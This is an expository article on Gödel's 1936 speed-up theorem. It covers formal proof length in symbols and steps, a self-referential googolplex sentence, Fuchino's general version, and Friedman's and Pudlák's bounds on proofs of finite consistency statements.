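# Gödel's speed-up theorem on the length of proofs

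## Formal theories, the length of a proof, and what Gödel announced in 1936

Gödel's speed-up theorem is a result in mathematical logic about the length of proofs. It compares two sets of axioms for arithmetic, one stronger than the other. The stronger axioms prove some new theorems, and they also give shorter proofs of some theorems that the weaker axioms already prove. For any computable function f (one that a program can calculate), such as f(l) = 1,000,000l or f(l) = 2^l, infinitely many of these shared theorems have a proof of some length l from the stronger axioms, while every proof from the weaker axioms is longer than f(l).

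Kurt Gödel, the Austrian logician best known for his two incompleteness theorems of 1931, announced the speed-up theorem in 1936 in a two-page note, "Über die Länge von Beweisen" ("On the length of proofs"). The note did not include a proof. Samuel Buss, a logician at the University of California, San Diego, supplied one in 1994. In *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, a lecture for the ninetieth anniversary of the incompleteness theorems, Buss (2021) credits Gödel with the first study of proof length.

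### Theories and proofs

Proofs in textbooks and journals leave out steps the reader can fill in, so their length on the page means little. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, wrote in 1893, in a passage Buss quotes, that a proof can look short merely because its author has skipped many steps. Comparing lengths requires proofs with every step written down and a fixed list of the kinds of step allowed.

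A formal theory consists of a formal language, axioms and rules of inference, and a computer can check its proofs. The language determines which strings of symbols are formulas. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and the last formula is the theorem. Gödel wrote in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931) that large parts of mathematics had already been formalized in this way, so that proofs proceed by a few mechanical rules. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, treats checkability as the one property that every formalization of proof must have. He also requires the check to be fast, with computing time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the proof's length.

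Most of the work on Gödel's claim uses Hilbert-style calculi, named after the German mathematician David Hilbert. Their main rule is modus ponens, which derives B from the formulas A and A → B ("if A then B"). Nearly everything else comes from axiom schemes, which are patterns with blanks, such as A → (B → A). Every way of filling the blanks with formulas gives an axiom. Another scheme is ∀x P(x) → P(t), which means that if everything has the property P, then so does the thing that the term t names. One scheme supplies infinitely many axioms, some of them very long, which matters when measuring the length of a proof.

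### Peano arithmetic and the higher orders

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. Its language has a symbol 0, a symbol S for the successor (the next number), and symbols for addition and multiplication. The number three is written as the numeral S(S(S(0))). Six axioms give the basic facts: 0 is not the successor of any number, different numbers have different successors, x + 0 = x, x + S(y) = S(x + y), x · 0 = 0, and x · S(y) = x · y + x. The remaining axioms come from the scheme of induction, which has one axiom for each formula A(x): if A holds of 0, and if for every number x that satisfies A, S(x) does too, then A holds of every number.

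"First-order" means that the variables stand only for numbers. PA can define the prime numbers with a formula, but it has no sentences that begin "for every set of numbers". Second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of numbers and a comprehension scheme, which Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, gives in the form "There is an X such that, for any n, X(n) iff φ(n)". This means that every condition φ that the language can express defines a set. Third-order arithmetic adds sets of sets of numbers, and so on upwards. The objects become more abstract at each stage, but the proofs remain finite lists of formulas that a computer can check.

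Buss writes Z_i for arithmetic of order i + 1, so that Z_0 is PA and Z_1 is second-order arithmetic. Ketland writes Z_n for arithmetic of order n, so PA is Z_1. Buss also counts from 1 in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, a survey of work by the logician Rohit Parikh, where he writes PA*_1 for the first-order theory. The theorem is the same in every numbering because it always compares one order with the next, but an index copied from one article into another can be off by one.

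Each theory in the series is stronger than the one before. Z_1 can define the set of all true sentences in the language of PA, which PA cannot do. It can then prove that the axioms of PA belong to that set, that the rules of inference never lead out of it, and that 0 = 1 does not belong to it. So Z_1 proves that PA never yields a contradiction. In the same way, each Z_{i+1} proves the consistency of Z_i.

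### Computable functions, and proofs as numbers

A function f on the natural numbers is computable, or "recursive", if some program, given any n, prints f(n) after a finite time. Alan Turing made this notion exact in 1936 by describing an abstract machine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* recounts, he also proved that some real numbers are uncomputable, meaning that no such machine can print their digits one after another.

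Computable functions can grow very fast. For example, a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below, is computable. But some functions outgrow every computable function. Let B(n) be the longest running time of any program with at most n symbols that eventually halts when run without input. If a computable function bounded B, one could find out whether a given program ever halts by running it for the time the bound allows, but Turing's work rules out any general method for doing this. A theorem that no computable function bounds a gap is therefore much stronger than a theorem that the gap is exponential, or a tower of exponentials.

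Gödel's claim concerns proofs, but PA has vocabulary only for numbers. His 1931 paper showed how to express statements about proofs in arithmetic by assigning a code number to every symbol, every formula and every finite list of formulas. Since checking a proof is mechanical, calculation can settle whether p is the code of a proof in T of the formula with code q, and a formula of arithmetic expresses this relation between p and q. *Mathematics and Set Theory* (Fuchino 2018), an expository article in Japanese, carries out the coding inside a weak set theory and states the requirement it must meet. For any given list of formulas, the weak theory must prove the coded statement that the list is a proof from T if it is one, and the negation of that statement if it is not.

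Two such sentences recur throughout the subject. Pr_T(φ) is the arithmetical sentence saying that T proves φ, or more literally that some number is the code of a proof of φ in T. Con(T) says that T proves no contradiction, or more literally that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T. Pr_T(φ) is a Σ1 sentence, meaning that it asserts the existence of a number with some property that can be checked by calculation. Con(T) is a Π1 sentence, which asserts that all numbers have such a property. PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, because a proof can name a suitable number and carry out the calculation, but no finite calculation can check all the infinitely many cases of a true Π1 sentence.

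Gödel's incompleteness theorems concern whether a sentence has a proof, regardless of the proof's length. By the first theorem, in J. Barkley Rosser's form, any consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some sentence undecided, proving neither it nor its negation. Gödel's argument uses what logicians now call the diagonal lemma. For any property ψ that the language can express, there is a sentence σ for which the theory proves "σ holds if and only if the code of σ has the property ψ". If ψ is the property of not being the code of a provable sentence, then σ is true exactly when the theory does not prove it. By the second theorem, no consistent theory T of this kind proves Con(T). Fuchino gives this theorem a constructive form, in which a fixed procedure converts any proof of Con(T) inside T into a proof of a contradiction inside T. So PA does not prove Con(PA). Z_1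 does, so it has arithmetical theorems that PA lacks.

### Counting symbols and counting steps

Logicians measure a written-out proof in two main ways. Its symbol length is the number of symbols in it. Its step length is the number of lines, and a line counts as one step however long it is. For the symbol length of the shortest proof of φ in a theory T, Pudlak uses the notation ‖φ‖_T, which makes simple facts about proofs easy to state. If T has modus ponens, then

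‖ψ‖_T ≤ ‖φ‖_T + ‖φ → ψ‖_T + |ψ| + c,

where |ψ| is the number of symbols in ψ and c is a constant. To prove ψ, one can write out the shortest proof of φ, then the shortest proof of φ → ψ, and then ψ itself. The shortest proof of ψ can only be as long as this or shorter.

A trivial theorem shows how much the two measures can differ. Let **n** be the numeral for the number n, written as n copies of S followed by 0. The following is a proof that **n** = **n**, with brackets left out of the count.

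| Line | Formula | Justification | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∀x x = x | axiom of equality | 5 |
| 2 | ∀x x = x → **n** = **n** | instance of the scheme ∀x P(x) → P(t) | 2n + 9 |
| 3 | **n** = **n** | modus ponens from lines 1 and 2 | 2n + 3 |

The proof has three steps whatever n is, but it has 4n + 17 symbols, so for n = 1,000,000 it has 4,000,017. Buss uses binary numerals, which shorten the proof because a million then takes only about twenty digits. The number of symbols still grows without limit as n grows, while the number of steps stays at three.

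The two measures also behave differently under search. Over a finite alphabet, only finitely many strings have at most n symbols, so a program can go through them all and report whether φ has a proof that short. But there are infinitely many proofs with at most k steps, as Buss observes, because even a very short list of formulas can contain formulas of any size. A program therefore cannot go through them all.

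A bound on the number of symbols in a proof also bounds the number of steps, or lines, since every line contains at least one symbol. Bounding the number of symbols in terms of the number of lines is hard. Krajíček and Pudlák, in *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs in First Order Logic*, proved a reasonable bound of this kind for logic without function symbols. Function symbols make the problem considerably more complicated, because the formulas in a proof may then contain very large terms (expressions such as numerals, sums and products). Arithmetic usually has function symbols for addition and multiplication, which causes much of the difficulty in proving Gödel's claim as he stated it.

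### Three steps for every theorem

Symbol length depends fairly little on which of the commonly used calculi is chosen, since Pudlak reports that they translate into one another with at most a polynomial increase in size. Step length, however, depends heavily on the choice of axioms. Fuchino shows how to convert any theory T into a theory T* that proves exactly the same sentences and in which every theorem has a proof of three steps. This slightly improves a theorem from a 2014 book by the Japanese logician Kikuchi.

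The construction starts from the fact that a program can list all the theorems of T, by running through all possible proofs. Call them ψ_1, ψ_2, ψ_3 and so on. For each n, let η_n be the formula ψ_n ∧ ψ_n ∧ … ∧ ψ_n, which joins n copies of ψ_n with "and". The axioms of T* are all the formulas η_n and all the formulas η_n → ψ_n. Every theorem of T stands somewhere on the list as ψ_n, and it now has this proof:

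1. η_n (axiom)
2. η_n → ψ_n (axiom)
3. ψ_n (modus ponens)

T* proves nothing new, since each of its axioms already follows from T.

The repetition inside η_n allows a computer to check proofs. This would be impossible for a theory such as PA if all the theorems of T were taken as axioms directly, because no program can tell in general which sentences are theorems. The number of copies in η_n gives the position of the repeated formula in the list of theorems. Given a candidate for η_n, a program counts the copies, runs the listing as far as the nth entry, and compares. The candidate is an axiom exactly when the repeated formula matches that entry. (When a formula can be split into copies in more than one way, the program tries each of them.) Fuchino simplifies the check further by adding another stretch of repetition to η_n, this time with "or", which encodes a proof that ψ_n is the nth theorem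 on the list.

Buss describes an older variant based on a method of the logician William Craig. Its axioms have the form A ∧ (**k** = **k**), where k is the code of an ordinary proof of A, so decoding k recovers the full proof. In both versions, the work of proving the theorem adds to the length of a single line instead of the number of lines, so counting steps does not measure it.

This makes Gödel's claim about step length depend on the particular axioms used. If we replaced PA by its three-step version, no theorem of PA would need more than three steps, and second-order arithmetic could not shorten any proof by more than a step or two. The three-step version would also have an enormous speed-up over ordinary PA, although the two prove the same sentences. For this reason, Pudlak prefers to speak of the lengths of proofs in an axiomatization rather than in a theory.

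If length is counted in symbols, however, rearranging the axioms cannot create a gap that exceeds every computable bound. Suppose that T and T* prove the same sentences. Given n, a program can list all proofs in T* with at most n symbols. These prove only finitely many theorems, and the program can search for a proof of each one in T. Every search succeeds because T proves the same theorems. The length of the longest proof found is a computable bound on the number of symbols T needs for any theorem that T* proves in at most n symbols.

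Buss explains that Parikh required systems to be schematic in order to rule out constructions like Craig's. A schematic system has only finitely many axiom schemes and rules, which may restrict their variables with conditions such as "x does not occur in P". The standard Hilbert-style versions of PA and higher-order arithmetic are schematic, with induction and comprehension as schemes, but the three-step theories are not. In schematic systems, a proof with many steps reflects something about the theorem, and Gödel's claim makes sense as a claim about arithmetic as logicians ordinarily formalize it.

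### The claim and its later proofs

In his 1936 note, Gödel defined the length of a proof as the number of formulas in it. Twenty years later, in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann about how quickly a machine could search for proofs, he counted symbols instead. In the note, he compared arithmetic of each order with arithmetic of the next, looking at sentences that both prove. If we number these theories starting with PA as Z_0, his claim is the following.

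*For every i and every computable function g, there are infinitely many sentences φ, provable in Z_i, such that k > g(l), where k is the step length of the shortest proof of φ in Z_i and l is the step length of the shortest proof of φ in Z_{i+1}.*

For each choice of g, however fast it grows, there are such sentences φ, but different functions may require different sentences. The claim does not imply that typical theorems shorten in this way, or that any theorem a mathematician has cared about does. Gödel wrote that moving to the next order shortens infinitely many existing proofs "by an extraordinary amount", in the English translation that Ketland quotes.

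Buss also states a stronger form of the result, called unbounded speed-up. There are Π1 sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, …, all provable in Z_i, and a fixed number k such that Z_{i+1} proves each of them in at most k steps, while no fixed number of steps suffices for all of them in Z_i. This implies the version with computable functions and rules out uncomputable ones too. If any function g bounded the steps needed in Z_i by the steps needed in Z_{i+1}, the largest of g(1), …, g(k) would be enough steps to prove every φ_n in Z_i. This stronger form is possible only when length is counted in steps. Only finitely many theorems have proofs of at most k symbols, so some function always bounds the symbol lengths in the weaker theory, and one can show at most that no computable function does.

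The claim refers to computable functions. Going up an order adds theorems and shortens proofs, but Gödel added a remark to the note saying that it does not add computable functions. The encyclopedia article *Church Turing thesis* reports that he found something "absolute" in the concept of being computable in the lowest system of the series. A function f is computable in a theory if, for each n, the theory proves what the value f(n) is. A program can then calculate f by searching through the theory's proofs for one that states the value. Conversely, when a program calculates f(n), the calculation is a finite sequence of elementary operations, which arithmetic of the lowest order can verify. Gödel returned to the point in 1946 and contrasted computability with provability and definability, both of which vary with the language chosen.

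Gödel announced the speed-up theorem in 1936 but never published a proof, though reference works often say that he proved it that year. Cavagnetto uses the more accurate word, "announced", in *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*. It is unclear from Gödel's note whether he had an argument that works when length is counted in steps, or one that works only when it is counted in symbols.

Others supplied the proofs over several decades, and Buss gives the sequence. Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, proved the result for symbol length. Parikh in 1973 and Jan Krajíček in 1989 proved it for step length, as Gödel had intended, but only for languages whose function symbols each take a single argument. In Parikh's version, S is the only function symbol, and addition and multiplication are relations between three numbers, so the large terms that cause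 difficulties for Krajíček and Pudlák cannot arise. Parikh's 1973 paper compared second-order with first-order arithmetic, and he extended the result to every pair of neighbouring orders in his introduction to Gödel's note for the 1986 edition of the *Collected Works*. The case of the usual language, in which one can write x + y and x · y as terms, remained open until Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave what he called the "first publicly known proof".

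## A sentence that says its own proof is long

The simplest example of speed-up is a sentence about the length of its own proofs. A googol is 10^100, and a googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol. Let G be this sentence:

*This sentence has no proof in PA with fewer than a googolplex symbols.*

If PA is consistent, G is true and PA proves it, but every proof of G in PA has at least a googolplex symbols. Adding Con(PA) as an axiom gives the theory PA + Con(PA), which has a proof of G short enough for a person to write out.

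The sentence in Gödel's 1931 paper "asserts its own unprovability", as *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) puts it. G differs from that sentence by one clause, which limits the length of the proof. Because of this limit, G concerns finitely many possible proofs instead of infinitely many, so PA can prove it.

### Why G is true, and how each theory proves it

The first four steps show that G is true if PA is consistent.

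1. Suppose G is false. Then PA has a proof P of G with fewer than a googolplex symbols.
2. Checking a proof is a calculation, and PA can carry out any particular calculation. So PA proves that P is a proof of G with fewer than a googolplex symbols.
3. The existence of such a proof is exactly what G denies. So PA proves the negation of G.
4. But P is a proof of G, so PA proves both G and its negation, and is inconsistent.

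A consistent PA therefore has no proof of G below a googolplex symbols. It does have a longer one.

5. Only finitely many strings have fewer than a googolplex symbols. None of them is a proof of G, by steps 1 to 4.
6. For each string, a calculation confirms that it is not a proof of G, and PA can carry out that calculation.
7. PA can also prove that the list of strings is complete. Together, these results make up a proof of G.

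The short proof in PA + Con(PA) does not go through the strings.

8. Steps 1 to 4 are elementary reasoning about finite strings, and PA can formalize them. The result is a proof in PA of Con(PA) → G.
9. Con(PA) is an axiom of the stronger theory, so modus ponens gives G.

In step 8, P is now a variable, so there is no particular string to check. PA has to prove in general that whenever a string passes the check for being a proof, PA proves that it passes. This requires a formal treatment of strings, proofs and calculations, which makes the proof much longer in symbols than in English. But the length hardly depends on the googolplex, and a much larger number would do equally well, provided it has a short name.

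### How many strings the check covers

The number of strings depends on the alphabet. Tourlakis, in *Supplementary Notes on Gödel’s Incompleteness*, uses ten logical symbols (¬, ∨, ∧, →, ≡, =, ∃, ∀ and two brackets) and five arithmetical ones (0, S, +, × and <), besides the variables. Three more symbols cover everything else: the letter x and a prime, for variables x, x′, x″ and so on, and a mark to separate the lines of a proof. With these 18 symbols, the number of strings shorter than N symbols is

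1 + 18 + 18² + … + 18^(N−1) = (18^N − 1)/17.

For N = 10 there are 210,027,483,919 strings. Since 18 is about 10^1.255, setting N to a googolplex gives roughly 10^(1.255 × googolplex) strings. A proof that deals with each string separately needs at least one line for each, so it is far longer than a googolplex symbols, the bound in G. A method of Pavel Pudlák's gives shorter proofs of G in PA by replacing the exhaustive check with a proof whose length is at most a fixed power of a googolplex. Even a proof of that length could not be written down, because the observable universe contains only roughly 10^80 atoms, too few for even a googol of symbols.

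### A short proof that a proof exists

PA has no short proof of G, but it has a short proof that G is provable in PA. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* gives the argument for sentences of this kind, which it calls Parikh sentences. If PA has no proof of G, then it has none below a googolplex symbols, so G is true. But if G is true, the exhaustive check yields a proof of G. Assuming that PA has no proof of G therefore leads to a contradiction, so PA has one. PA can formalize this reasoning in a short proof of Pr_PA(G), without assuming Con(PA).

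Parikh published the result in 1971. According to Buss, he showed that the proof of a sentence A can be longer than the proof of Pr_PA(A) by any primitive recursive amount. Primitive recursive functions, which include towers of exponentials, are those a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Parikh extended this result to repeated uses of the predicate, as in "PA proves that PA proves A".

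One might expect PA to pass from Pr_PA(G) to G in one more step. The inequality for modus ponens shows what this step costs:

‖G‖_PA ≤ ‖Pr_PA(G)‖_PA + ‖Pr_PA(G) → G‖_PA + |G| + c.

The left side is at least a googolplex. On the right, the first term, |G| and c are all small, so the shortest proof of Pr_PA(G) → G must have nearly a googolplex symbols. This implication is an instance of reflection, the principle that what a given theory proves is true. PA proves this instance because it proves G, but it has no short proof of it. PA + Con(PA) does, since it has a short proof of G.

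### Constructing the self-reference

The words "this sentence" have no direct translation into arithmetic, but even in ordinary language a sentence can refer to itself without them. The philosopher W. V. Quine used one way of doing this for the liar paradox. Applied to G, it gives: "has no short proof when appended to its own quotation" has no short proof when appended to its own quotation. The sentence describes how to build a sentence, and anyone who follows the description gets the original sentence back.

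The diagonal lemma does the same with code numbers instead of quotations. Fuchino attributes it to a 1934 book by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The construction for G goes as follows.

1. Let E(x) be the formula "the sentence with code x has no proof in PA with fewer than a googolplex symbols".
2. Let D be the function that takes the code of a formula B(x), puts the numeral for that code in place of x, and returns the code of the resulting sentence. D only manipulates symbols, so it is computable, and a formula of PA expresses it.
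3. Let H(x) be the formula E(D(x)), and let h be its code.
4. Let G be the sentence H(**h**), which is E(D(**h**)).

By the definition of D, the number D(h) is the code of the sentence obtained by putting **h** into H(x), which is G. So G is equivalent to "G has no proof in PA with fewer than a googolplex symbols", and PA proves this equivalence by calculating D(h). Since PA has no function symbol for D, step 3 strictly requires the longer formula "for every y, if y is the value of D at x, then E(y)", which Fuchino's proof of the lemma uses.

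### Short names for large numbers

G has to be short, because every proof of G contains it. If the googolplex appeared in G as a numeral of the form S(S(…S(0)…)), G would have more than a googolplex symbols. PA + Con(PA) would then have no short proof of G either, and there would be no significant speed-up. Binary numerals are also too long, since a googolplex has about 3.3 × 10^100 binary digits. Addition and multiplication do not help much, because the value of a term with k symbols is at most exponential in k.

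PA can, however, define exponentiation by a formula with three variables that holds exactly when z = x^y. With that formula, we can refer to a googolplex in a modest number of symbols, as the number z such that, for some y, y = 10^100 and z = 10^y. Buss describes the general method of using a formula that defines a very large number to get short true sentences with very long proofs.

The code h causes a smaller difficulty of the same kind. If H(x) has 1,000 symbols from the alphabet of 18, reading it as a base-18 number gives a code of about 1,255 decimal digits. It would be impossible to write the numeral for h as a row of S's, but in binary it takes about 4,200 digits. So G needs a binary numeral for h and a defining formula for the googolplex.

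### Fuchino's general theorem

The googolplex is one large number among many. Fuchino proves a version of the speed-up theorem in which any computable function can set the length. He works with theories that contain a weak set theory, and notes that coding strings as numbers would allow PA as the starting point instead. Let T be such a theory, and suppose it is consistent. For every computable function f, there is a formula φ(x) with two properties:

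- (α) For every n, T proves φ(**n**), but every proof of φ(**n**) in T has complexity at least f(n).
- (β) T + Con(T) proves "for all x, φ(x)".

Fuchino codes proofs as finite sets and measures their complexity by rank. The empty set has rank 0, and any other finite set has a rank one higher than the highest rank among its elements. This measure is coarse, because there are 16 sets with rank below 4, 65,536 with rank below 5, and 2^65,536 with rank below 6, a number with 19,729 digits. Fuchino says he chose rank for mathematical neatness, and that the position of a proof in any fixed listing of proofs would serve as well. The argument only requires that finitely many proofs lie below any bound and that a calculation can list them. The number of symbols in a proof also meets both conditions, so from here on complexity can mean that number.

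The diagonal lemma supplies a formula φ(x) for which T proves this equivalence:

φ(x) ↔ no proof of φ(**x**) in T has complexity below f(x).

With T = PA and f(n) = 10^(10^n), the sentence φ(**100**) says of itself what G says of itself.

Two lemmas give (α). The first is that T proves φ(**n**) for every n. Suppose that for some n it does not. Then T has no proof of φ(**n**) with complexity below f(n). There are only finitely many candidates below f(n), and T can prove, case by case, that none of them is a proof of φ(**n**). By the equivalence, T then proves φ(**n**), contrary to the supposition. This lemma does not require T to be consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence.

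The second lemma is that no proof of φ(**n**) has complexity below f(n). Suppose P is a proof of φ(**n**) with complexity below f(n). Then T proves φ(**n**) and so, by the equivalence, proves that no such proof exists. But P can be checked in T, so T also proves that P is such a proof. T is therefore inconsistent, which contradicts the theorem's assumption that T is consistent.

For (β), we repeat the second lemma inside T + Con(T). Suppose φ(x) fails for some x. Then there is a proof p of φ(**x**) in T with complexity below f(x). So T proves φ(**x**), and hence proves that no such proof exists. But checking p gives a proof in T that one does exist. This makes T inconsistent, contrary to Con(T). Therefore φ(x) holds for every x. As Fuchino points out, x and p here are variables of the formal theory, so one proof of fixed length covers infinitely many cases.

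A referee of Fuchino's article asked where this argument uses the principle Pr_T(φ) → Pr_T(Pr_T(φ)), which says that if T proves φ, then T proves that T proves φ. Standard proofs of the second incompleteness theorem require this principle. Fuchino answers that translating the second lemma into the formal theory already covers it. This happens at the step where the check of p becomes a proof in T, which takes much of the work in a fully written-out proof of (β).

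### From the formula to computable bounds

To derive a speed-up theorem from (α) and (β), suppose that a computable function g bounds the length of a theorem's shortest proof in T in terms of the length of its shortest proof in T + Con(T). Let f(n) be one more than the largest of g(0), g(1), …, g(n²), and let φ be the formula that Fuchino's theorem provides for this f. In T + Con(T), we can prove φ(**n**) by taking the fixed proof of "for all x, φ(x)" and substituting **n** for x. This takes at most an + b symbols, for some constants a and b, even if **n** is written as a row of S's.

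The constants a and b depend on φ, which depends on f, so we cannot use them to choose f. But n² exceeds an + b for all large enough n, whatever a and b are. For those n, the shortest proof of φ(**n**) in T + Con(T) has some length l ≤ n², while every proof in T has at least f(n) symbols, and f(n) > g(l). So the bound g fails for infinitely many sentences φ(**n**).

Each Z_{i+1} contains Z_i and proves Con(Z_i), so it has these short proofs too, though each one also includes a proof of Con(Z_i). Applying Fuchino's method to Z_i therefore gives Gödel's 1936 claim, with proof length measured in symbols instead of steps.

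### The second incompleteness theorem as a consequence

Fuchino also derives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem from the speed-up theorem. Suppose that T is consistent and proves Con(T). Take f(n) = n², with complexity measured in symbols, and let φ be the resulting formula. By (β), T + Con(T) proves "for all x, φ(x)". Since T proves Con(T), T alone also proves this sentence. T then proves each φ(**n**) in at most an + b symbols, for some constants a and b. When n is large, this is less than n², which contradicts (α). So a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

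If T could prove its own consistency, T would already have the short proofs that Con(T) makes possible. This derivation still has the difficult part of the usual proofs, because (β) also requires T to formalize an argument about its own proofs.

The theorem assumes that T is consistent but not that T + Con(T) is, and the second does not follow from the first. For example, let T be PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, T is consistent if PA is. But T proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that T, which contains PA, is inconsistent. T + Con(T) is then inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory has short proofs of every sentence, including false ones. Short proofs in T + Con(T) are therefore useful only if there is reason to believe that Con(T) is safe to add. Mathematicians generally accept Con(PA) because they take the axioms of PA to be true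 of the natural numbers.

### Sentences about proofs, and the measure of length

G and the sentences φ(**n**) are only about proofs. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* describes the sentence in Gödel's own proof as having "no real mathematical content", and the same is true of G. Nobody would look for a proof of G in PA except to illustrate the theorem.

Fuchino concedes that φ is artificial but thinks the theorem matters for ordinary mathematics. He considers a function f with a short definition for which f(8) exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. T then proves φ(**8**), but nobody can write out a proof in T, while a stronger theory that proves Con(T) has a proof that fits on paper. He argues that an open problem could be in the same position, so even a mathematician who cares only about the theorems of T has a reason to study stronger theories. The argument shows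 that this is possible but not how often it happens. The construction gives one family of sentences for each f, all built from the proof predicate of T. Logicians have found more natural theorems of PA with enormously long proofs, but for pairs of set theories of different strength, Fuchino, writing in 2018, knew of no example that doesn't mention proofs.

The argument also depends on measuring the length of a proof in symbols, not steps. If we change G to "this sentence has no proof in PA with fewer than a million steps", steps 1 to 4 still work, and the new sentence is true if PA is consistent. But infinitely many proofs have fewer than a million steps, so we can't check them all, and the argument no longer shows that PA proves the sentence.

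In some theories the corresponding sentence has no proof at all. One example is the sentence "this sentence has no proof in the three-step theory with fewer than four steps", where the three-step theory is the three-step version of PA. If the theory proved this sentence, it would do so in three steps, and checking that proof would yield a contradiction. So if the theory is consistent, the sentence is true but the theory does not prove it. Because the limit of four steps excludes no proofs, the sentence amounts to Gödel's original one. Buss also used self-reference in his first proof of Gödel's claim for length measured in steps, but he had to restrict the axioms and find another way to show that the weaker theory proves the sentences.

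## Statements that no short contradiction exists

G is useful only as an illustration, but mathematicians care whether their axioms can lead to a contradiction. For a theory T and a number n, let Con_T(n) be the arithmetical sentence saying that T has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. Con(T) is equivalent to "for all x, Con_T(x)", and none of these sentences refers to itself.

A consistent T proves Con_T(n) for every n. As in the long proof of G, T can check every string that is short enough. Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, note that even a very weak theory can do this, but the number of strings grows exponentially with n.

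T + Con(T) can prove Con_T(n) without the exhaustive check. It has a short proof of "for all x, Con_T(x)", and substituting n for x gives Con_T(n) in about log n symbols. This proof doesn't work in T, because by the second incompleteness theorem T does not prove Con(T). But T might have a proof of Con_T(n) that is much shorter than the exhaustive check, so the speed-up depends on the length of T's shortest proof. For many theories, including PA, this length lies between two fixed powers of n, so the speed-up on these sentences is exponential but no greater. Replacing n with a fast-growing function of n makes the speed-up far larger.

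The length of these proofs also matters to anyone who doubts that PA is consistent. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) imagines a sceptic who accepts only some weak principles of reasoning. A proof of Con_PA(n) from those principles, with n close to the length of the longest proof anyone could handle, would persuade her that looking for a contradiction in PA is a waste of time. The proof would be less persuasive if it were much longer than n symbols, because it would rule out only contradictions much shorter than itself.

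### Short numerals and short checks

Like G, Con_T(n) needs a short name for its number, and Pudlák builds numerals from binary digits. The number 13, which is 1101 in binary, becomes

1 + 2 · (0 + 2 · (1 + 2 · 1)),

where 1 stands for S(0) and 2 for 1 + 1. The length of such a numeral is proportional to log n, so Con_T(n) also has only about log n symbols.

The lower bound on proofs of Con_T(n) also requires that whenever a string of m symbols is a proof in T, T has a fairly short proof of that fact. If this second proof needed 2^m symbols, the argument below would show only that proofs of Con_T(n) have at least about log n symbols, which we already know because the sentence itself is that long.

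Pudlák shows that if φ has a proof in T with at most m symbols, then this fact has a proof whose length is at most a fixed power of m, even in Robinson arithmetic. This theory has the six basic axioms of PA and the axiom that every number except 0 is a successor, but no induction. His result covers every relation in the class NP. A relation is in NP if it holds exactly when there is a certificate whose length and checking time are both bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. For the relation "φ has a proof in T with at most m symbols", the certificate is the proof itself.

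To see why such facts have short proofs, consider the record of the program's run, written out as one long string. The record is correct if every small group of neighbouring symbols in it fits one of a fixed list of patterns. Robinson arithmetic can check these groups one at a time, with a short proof for each, and then conclude that a certificate exists. The number of groups is polynomial in m. So there is a constant k, depending on T, such that for all large m:

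*If φ has a proof in T with at most m symbols, then T proves that it does, using at most m^k symbols.*

### The lower bound

Harvey Friedman, a logician at Ohio State University, proved the first lower bound in a manuscript of 1979 that he never published, and Pavel Pudlák published a proof in 1986. Let T be a consistent theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognize in polynomial time. Then there is a number ε > 0 such that, for every n,

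‖Con_T(n)‖_T > n^ε.

Friedman (2006), in *My Forty Years on His Shoulders*, calls this "finite second incompleteness". The proof follows the usual proof of the second incompleteness theorem while counting symbols. Let A_m be the sentence "T has no proof of this sentence with m symbols or fewer", which is G with m in place of the googolplex. Suppose m is large and k is at least 2.

1. Suppose T has a proof of A_m with at most m symbols.
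2. By the construction of A_m, a few more symbols turn this into a proof in T that A_m has no proof with at most m symbols.
3. But A_m does have such a proof, so T proves that it does, using at most m^k symbols.
4. Joining these two proofs gives a contradiction in T with at most 2m^k symbols. Since T is consistent, the supposition in step 1 is false, and every proof of A_m has more than m symbols.
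5. T can formalize steps 1 to 4 with a variable in place of m. A single proof then covers every large m, and substituting a numeral gives a short proof in T of Con_T(2m^k) → A_m. Its length is at most a fixed power of log m.
6. By the inequality for modus ponens, ‖A_m‖_T is at most ‖Con_T(2m^k)‖_T plus a power of log m. Since ‖A_m‖_T is more than m, the shortest proof of Con_T(2m^k) has nearly m symbols.

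If n = 2m^k, then m = (n/2)^(1/k), which is larger than n^ε for any ε below 1/k once n is large enough. For other n, we can use the largest m with 2m^k < n, because Con_T(n) implies Con_T(2m^k) by a short proof. A smaller ε makes the bound hold for the finitely many small values of n.

Step 5 is the hardest to write out in full. It uses a version of the principle Pr_T(φ) → Pr_T(Pr_T(φ)) that also bounds the length of the proof of Pr_T(φ) in terms of the length of the proof of φ.

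The exponent depends on how much work it takes to confirm a proof. If the work is m², the bound is about n^(1/2), so for n = 10^100 the shortest proof of Con_T(n) has about 10^50 symbols. Friedman (2017), in *Goedel's Second*, explains that his manuscript had only n^(1/4) because he took the work to be m² and his argument required it twice. The 2017 version, which has the same structure as the steps above, requires it once. He adds that m² now looks far too pessimistic to him, and that the true figure is probably m multiplied by something like a logarithm.

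The lower bound implies the second incompleteness theorem, much as Fuchino's theorem does, because if T proved Con(T), it would prove each Con_T(n) in about log n symbols. Pudlák (2016) concedes in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that this is an unnatural way to prove Gödel's theorem. But he has used such estimates to show that one weak theory of arithmetic does not prove a restricted form of consistency for another theory that appears to be even weaker.

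### Truth for formulas of limited size

T can prove Con_T(n) without going through all the strings. Pudlák showed in 1986 that for many theories there is a constant K such that, for all n above 1,

‖Con_T(n)‖_T ≤ n^K.

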